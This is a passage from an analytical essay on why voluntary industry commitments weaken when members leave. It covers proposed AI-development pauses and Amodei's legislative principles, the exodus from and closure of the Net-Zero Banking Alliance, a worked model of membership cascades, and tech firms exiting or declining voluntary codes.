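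According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic, partly with the help of AI, was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week delay would lose as much progress as a 12-week delay a year earlier. But Anthropic could take a six-week break every quarter and still advance at about the previous year's pace.

The American government has given developers little encouragement to slow down. The Greek technology site Infocom reports that Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up, and has warned that strict regulation could hold back American progress. Anthropic had already cited the political climate as a reason for giving up its pledge. A developer that pauses can't count on the government to restrain its competitors.

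### Amodei's case for legislation

By November 2026 Amodei was arguing that voluntary restraint needed law behind it, because a single company that abandoned its commitments could endanger the public. He wrote that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He proposed five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

1. They should assess risks before they train, use internally or release a new frontier model, and disclose serious incidents.
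2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders should test and audit them, with the authorities able to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. They should give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. They should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait.
5. The authorities should be able to stop the training or deployment of models whose safeguards don't match their capabilities.

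The fourth principle would make Anthropic's own 14-day wait at least four times as long. If only Anthropic waited 60 days, its competitors could use the time to catch up, but if every developer had to wait, a company two months ahead would keep its lead.

Leading developers naturally favor rules that preserve their advantage. Freedom Bunker reported that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, said such rules would let established developers with large legal teams write the law and shut others out. He also complained that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the officials who would have the power to stop a model. Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's September proposals all benefited Anthropic, which could revise them when they became inconvenient. He noted that they would require competitors to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic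 already had.

The second part of Karpf's criticism applies less to the November proposals, since Anthropic couldn't revise a statute by itself. The proposals also don't look like a typical attempt to protect an established company. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and developers to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed the rules. A company mainly seeking protection would more likely ask for a single national standard and immunity from lawsuits.

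Still, the cost of audits and evaluators would burden a new developer approaching the frontier more than Anthropic, which already pays for them. Lawmakers could reduce this advantage by having a public agency run the tests or by charging developers according to revenue. They would also need to keep the leading companies from choosing the standards, because a newcomer that could afford a test might still fail it if it were written around its competitors' methods.

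## Firms that leave or refuse to join

An industry body can't take away more than membership is worth, because a firm facing a bigger loss can resign. Suppose a developer gains $300 million a year from belonging to a safety body, before the cost of following its rules (all figures here are invented). It will accept a rule that costs it $200 million a year. If the body adds another that costs $150 million a year, the developer is $50 million a year worse off as a member, so it leaves. The same limit applies to fines. A developer whose permanent membership is worth $1 billion might pay a $500 million fine to stay in, but would resign over a $2 billion fine unless a court could make it pay.

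The firms that leave first are likely to be those that would have to change the most. Under a rule requiring eight weeks of testing, for example, a developer that tests its models for one week would have to delay every release by seven weeks, while one that already tests for eight would change nothing. An industry body that starts to enforce its rules may therefore lose its careless members without making them more careful.

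### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance at its height

The United Nations Environment Programme launched the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with 43 banks in April 2021, and the alliance had grown to 144 by October 2024, according to UNEP FI, the programme's finance initiative. Its members, which held more than 40 per cent of the world's banking assets, promised to align their lending and investment with net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050.

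A new member had 18 months to set its first targets for reducing the emissions it financed in carbon-intensive industries, and then 12 months to publish a plan for meeting them (UNEP FI, 2024). By the end of May 2024, 97 per cent of the banks due to have set targets had done so, and 65 per cent of those due to have published plans had, according to UNEP's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance 2024 Progress Report* (2024).

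These figures show how many banks produced the documents, and producing documents is much easier for banks than changing whom they lend to. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) points out that the alliance could remove a bank that failed to report its progress, but that it was unclear whether a bank would face any penalty for missing its targets.

Members had already used the threat of leaving to limit what the alliance asked of them. In 2022 several large American banks, including JPMorgan and Bank of America, threatened to leave because a UN campaign that accredited the alliance's pledges had set strict targets for phasing out coal, oil and gas. The alliance then clarified that it would impose no additional requirements, according to GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance*.

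### The American banks leave

In March 2024 members voted to tighten the rules so that their targets would have to cover capital markets business, in which a bank helps clients issue bonds and shares. UNEP FI (2024) notes that this was the largest source of attributable emissions for some banks. Sustainable Investor reported that the change needed more than half of the members to vote and two thirds of those voting to support it, and that it would take effect in November 2025. If each bank had one vote, the six largest American banks had about 4 per cent of the votes, so they could weaken a rule far more by threatening to leave than by voting against it.

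Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on 6 December 2024. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley followed within four weeks, and JPMorgan left in the second week of January. Reuters' *Wall Street banks' exodus from climate alliance sparks anger* (2025) reports that the alliance had 142 members with $64 trillion in assets just before JPMorgan left. It had almost the same number of members in March 2024, but they held $74 trillion in assets. An AI body that lost one leading developer and gained three small ones could similarly report a growing membership.

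None of the six banks gave an official reason for leaving, and all said they still meant to reach net zero by 2050. The tighter rules may have contributed. Each of the first five to leave earned more in fees that December from arranging finance for fossil fuels than for green energy, according to an analysis Reuters cites. But the capital markets rule would not take effect for almost a year, and the banks left within weeks of Donald Trump's election. Republican politicians had also spent two years warning members that they might be breaking antitrust law, especially if they reduced finance for fossil fuel companies.

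The pressure from Texas is the best documented. A state law bars public bodies from signing contracts with companies that boycott the oil and gas industries. In October 2023 the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, began reviewing whether several banks fell under it, and he later said that banks in the alliance could lose their contracts with public bodies. He closed his review of Wells Fargo when it left, and those of Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan once all three had left. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Banks Cleared by Texas AG After Leaving NZBA* (2025) describes this as ending a threat to cut them off from municipal bond deals. The Bond Buyer reported that Paxton's office asked the banks still under review, including Canada's RBC, to update their answers about their memberships. RBC and other large Canadian banks left the alliance within weeks.

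These banks risked exclusion from a market because they belonged to the industry body, which is the reverse of the usual threat. In the deterrence formula, the yearly value of membership had become negative.

Leaving also became easier. The Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, a wider coalition of financial institutions, had required participants to belong to one of its member alliances. It dropped that requirement around the end of 2024, so a bank could leave the banking alliance and still take part in the coalition's work.

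### Looser rules, then closure

Some campaigners hoped the departures would allow the remaining members to be more ambitious. European banks had complained that they wanted stronger guidelines but that the Americans wouldn't agree, according to Patrick McCully of the campaign group Reclaim Finance, whom Reuters quotes. In April 2025, with the largest American banks gone, the remaining members voted to weaken the guidelines:

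| | Rules adopted in 2024 | Guidance adopted in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting targets | Mandatory, or explain why not | Recommended |
| Limit on global warming | 1.5°C | Well below 2°C, striving for 1.5°C |
| Targets for capital markets business | Required from November 2025 | Not required |

About 90 per cent of members supported the changes, according to GTR's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*. *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target* (Furness, 2025) reported that the alliance's chair, Shargiil Bashir, said the new rules better reflected the slow pace of change in the real economy. He also hoped they would attract more banks. The European banks may have been using the Americans as an excuse, or they may have wanted stronger rules only if their American competitors had to follow them too.

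Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in sustainable lending, left the alliance over the weaker rules on the day they were announced, calling them "watered down".

They also failed to keep the large banks in. Japanese lenders had left as well, and HSBC, Barclays and UBS followed in July and August. On 27 August the alliance paused its work and asked members to vote on whether to stop being a membership organisation (UNEP FI, 2025). Members voted to do so, and the alliance closed on 3 October 2025. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports that the alliance's guidance would remain available to any bank that wanted it. Like the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, the alliance closed without its critics winning an antitrust case.

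The asset managers' net-zero initiative also suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left (ESG Dive, 2025). In October it stopped asking members to commit to net-zero portfolios by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025). An industry body can make its rules easier to follow, but it can do much less about a penalty that a government attaches to membership.

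### Whether members had lent differently

The alliance's closure would be a serious loss if the alliance had changed how its members lent. Sastry and colleagues tested whether it had, using official records of almost all bank lending to companies in the euro area and data on European banks' lending to different industries around the world.

The study compared how lending changed after a bank joined, both in the industries it had promised to decarbonise and in the rest, with the same changes at banks that never joined. Members were larger and already lent more to polluting industries such as mining, so simply comparing them with other banks would have introduced a selection effect. Suppose a member's lending to oil companies grows by 2 per cent after it joins and its other lending grows by 5 per cent. If a bank outside the alliance has the same figures over the same period, membership probably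 didn't cause the slower growth in oil lending. Some of the tests also accounted for changes in how much each company wanted to borrow.

Members did not reduce their lending to the industries they had targeted any more than other banks did. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 2.6 per cent. Members also did not charge polluters higher interest rates or increase their financing of renewable power projects faster than non-members did.

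Emil Verner, one of the researchers, summed up the results for MIT Sloan as "more talk than action". Companies that borrowed from members were no more likely to set climate targets of their own, and they did not significantly reduce their emissions, even though banks often say they can do more good by keeping a polluting client and pressing it to change.

The study appeared in April 2024, three years after the alliance began, and most of the targets were for 2030, so a slower effect could have come later. It also covers European banks, not the American ones that left first. But it suggests that following the rules had cost members little by then. The American banks were therefore probably reacting more to political pressure, or to the costs they expected later, than to what the rules had already made them do.

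Membership might still have helped keep the banks' promises in place. In February 2025, within three months of leaving, Wells Fargo dropped its 2050 target for the emissions it finances. A bank that has dropped its target can't be embarrassed for missing it, even if its lending hasn't changed.

### How one departure can lead to others

When Barclays left the alliance, it said that most of the global banks had gone and that the alliance no longer had the membership to support Barclays' transition. A body can be worth belonging to partly because other firms are members. A developer may accept a delay only if most of its rivals accept the same one, and a safety label becomes less useful as fewer well-known companies carry it.

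The models of cartels and treaties described earlier check whether any single member would gain by leaving. That isn't enough if each departure changes what membership is worth to everyone else. Suppose six firms, A to F, belong to a body, and each stays only while a certain number of others remain. A needs one other member, B needs two, C three, D four, and E and F five each. All six are content to stay, since each has five others. Then F leaves because of a lawsuit:

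| Firm that leaves | Other members when it decides | Other members it needs | Members left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The body has lost all its members, although only F had any quarrel with it. The same would happen if E left first.

Now suppose that the six firms need 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5 others. When the firm that needs 5 leaves, each of the remaining five still has four others, more than any of them needs, so no other firm leaves.

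A small difference can decide which of these happens. In the first body, if E needed four others instead of five, it would stay after F left, and so would everyone else. The body's staff could prevent a collapse by winning over one hesitant member, if they knew which one. But firms rarely reveal how close they are to leaving, and those that want looser rules have a reason to exaggerate it.

The example also applies to expulsion, because the body loses a member whether the firm resigns or is expelled. In the first body, expelling F would make all the others leave, so F could break its promises knowing that the others couldn't expel it without breaking up the body.

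The banks' departures fit this pattern only partly. Five of the six large American banks left within a month, but they faced the same political pressure and might have left even if Goldman Sachs had stayed. Barclays' explanation is better evidence that one departure led to another, although Texas had been reviewing the bank too. More than 120 banks were still members in April 2025, so most were evidently willing to stay without the American banks, at least for the first few months.

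### Technology companies that left or stayed out

Technology companies have mostly left or refused to join voluntary schemes at little visible cost.

Baidu, the search and AI company, left the Partnership on AI in 2020, reportedly because of membership fees and financial pressure. It had been the first Chinese company to join, two years earlier. Relations between China and the United States were worsening when it left, so money may not have been the only reason. Baidu doesn't appear to have lost any business by leaving. The Partnership probably lost more, since it had wanted to include Chinese developers.

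Twitter, now X, withdrew from the European Union's voluntary code on disinformation in May 2023 without publicly explaining why. Three months earlier, the European Commission had said Twitter's first report under the code fell short of other companies' reports. Leaving meant Twitter didn't have to write any more of these reports, but a new law, the Digital Services Act, began to apply to the largest platforms that August. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros under the Act for misleading verification badges and for failings in its advertising archive and in researchers' access to data. The fine was not for leaving the code, and staying in it wouldn't have excused these breaches.

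In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU code for general-purpose AI, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which it supported. It said the rest of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Both companies must still comply with the Act, and the Commission had warned that companies outside the code might receive more requests for information. Neither appears to have lost customers over its decision.

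xAI's choice shows one advantage of letting firms accept part of a code. If the Commission had insisted on all or nothing, xAI might not have signed the safety chapter. But when firms can choose, each will tend to leave out the chapter that would require it to change the most.

In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg rejected Dario Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each developer has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, since users want agents they can trust and companies face "significant" liability for harm (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). As an example, he said Meta had delayed its Muse model by several months to improve safety and security, without asking competitors to wait. He also supported independent evaluators and called for more of them (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can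 self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

The evidence on reputational losses supports Zuckerberg's argument more strongly for failures that harm a developer's own customers than for a model that helps someone attack a stranger. Liability could give developers a reason to prevent such attacks, but it tends to come late. Thomas notes that Meta had agreed weeks earlier to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by American states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. A sum that large would worry any company, but by then Meta had been running both services for more than a decade.

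Meta's position has done it no obvious harm. It signed the White House Accord two weeks later, so it wasn't refusing all joint commitments. 李 reports that the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI isn't expected to assess Meta's models in its first round, though it might if they become capable enough. If the Authority's founders slow down in the meantime, Meta could gain customers by staying out.

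### Making membership worth more

An industry body can discourage firms from leaving by offering them more benefits. It could share better information about threats or persuade insurers to lower members' premiums. It can then demand more of members before they would leave, and this approach doesn't require a new law.

But a more valuable membership also attracts firms that want only the benefits. Banks in the alliance gained one such benefit, a better rating, for making the promise. Sastry and colleagues found that members' ratings for environmental and social responsibility from MSCI, a financial data company, improved substantially after they joined, although their lending didn't change.

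The same benefit is also worth different amounts to different firms. Early access to computing hardware might keep a start-up compliant but would matter little to Google, which designs its own AI chips. The leading developers, whose conduct matters most, generally have the least need for anything a body could offer. If a benefit were essential even to them, any firm denied it would probably file an antitrust suit. Such a benefit could also keep newcomers out. Some people in the industry already worry that the Standards Authority will become a barrier for developers of open models, according to 李.

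### Binding the firms outside

The alternative is to apply the rules to every firm, so that none gains by leaving. After the banking alliance closed, Singapore Law Watch published an article in which observers suggested that regulators and industry groups might need to fill the gap. Sastry and colleagues also see their results as supporting governments' efforts to make net-zero commitments more credible.

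The main objection is that governments don't reliably want such rules, and the firms they would bind can lobby against them. 李 reports that the Trump administration's draft executive order on AI oversight stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first, so Zuckerberg could influence what an industry body might become without having to belong to one.

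Governments can also use their power against a voluntary scheme, as Texas did. If a developer joins an AI safety body to please one administration, the next might treat its membership as evidence of a conspiracy to hold back American technology.

Companies inside a scheme may also support binding rules for selfish reasons, and the Federal Trade Commission's chairman suspects the AI developers of this. Their competitors could then have to follow rules they had no part in making.

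The European arrangement partly answers this objection, because Meta can refuse the code and avoid adopting its competitors' methods but must still meet the AI Act's duties. A regulator then has to judge each company's alternative, which can be slow. For example, the Commission fined X about 28 months after the Digital Services Act began to apply to the company. A developer with an annual discount factor of 0.5 would value a fine that far away at about a fifth of its amount.
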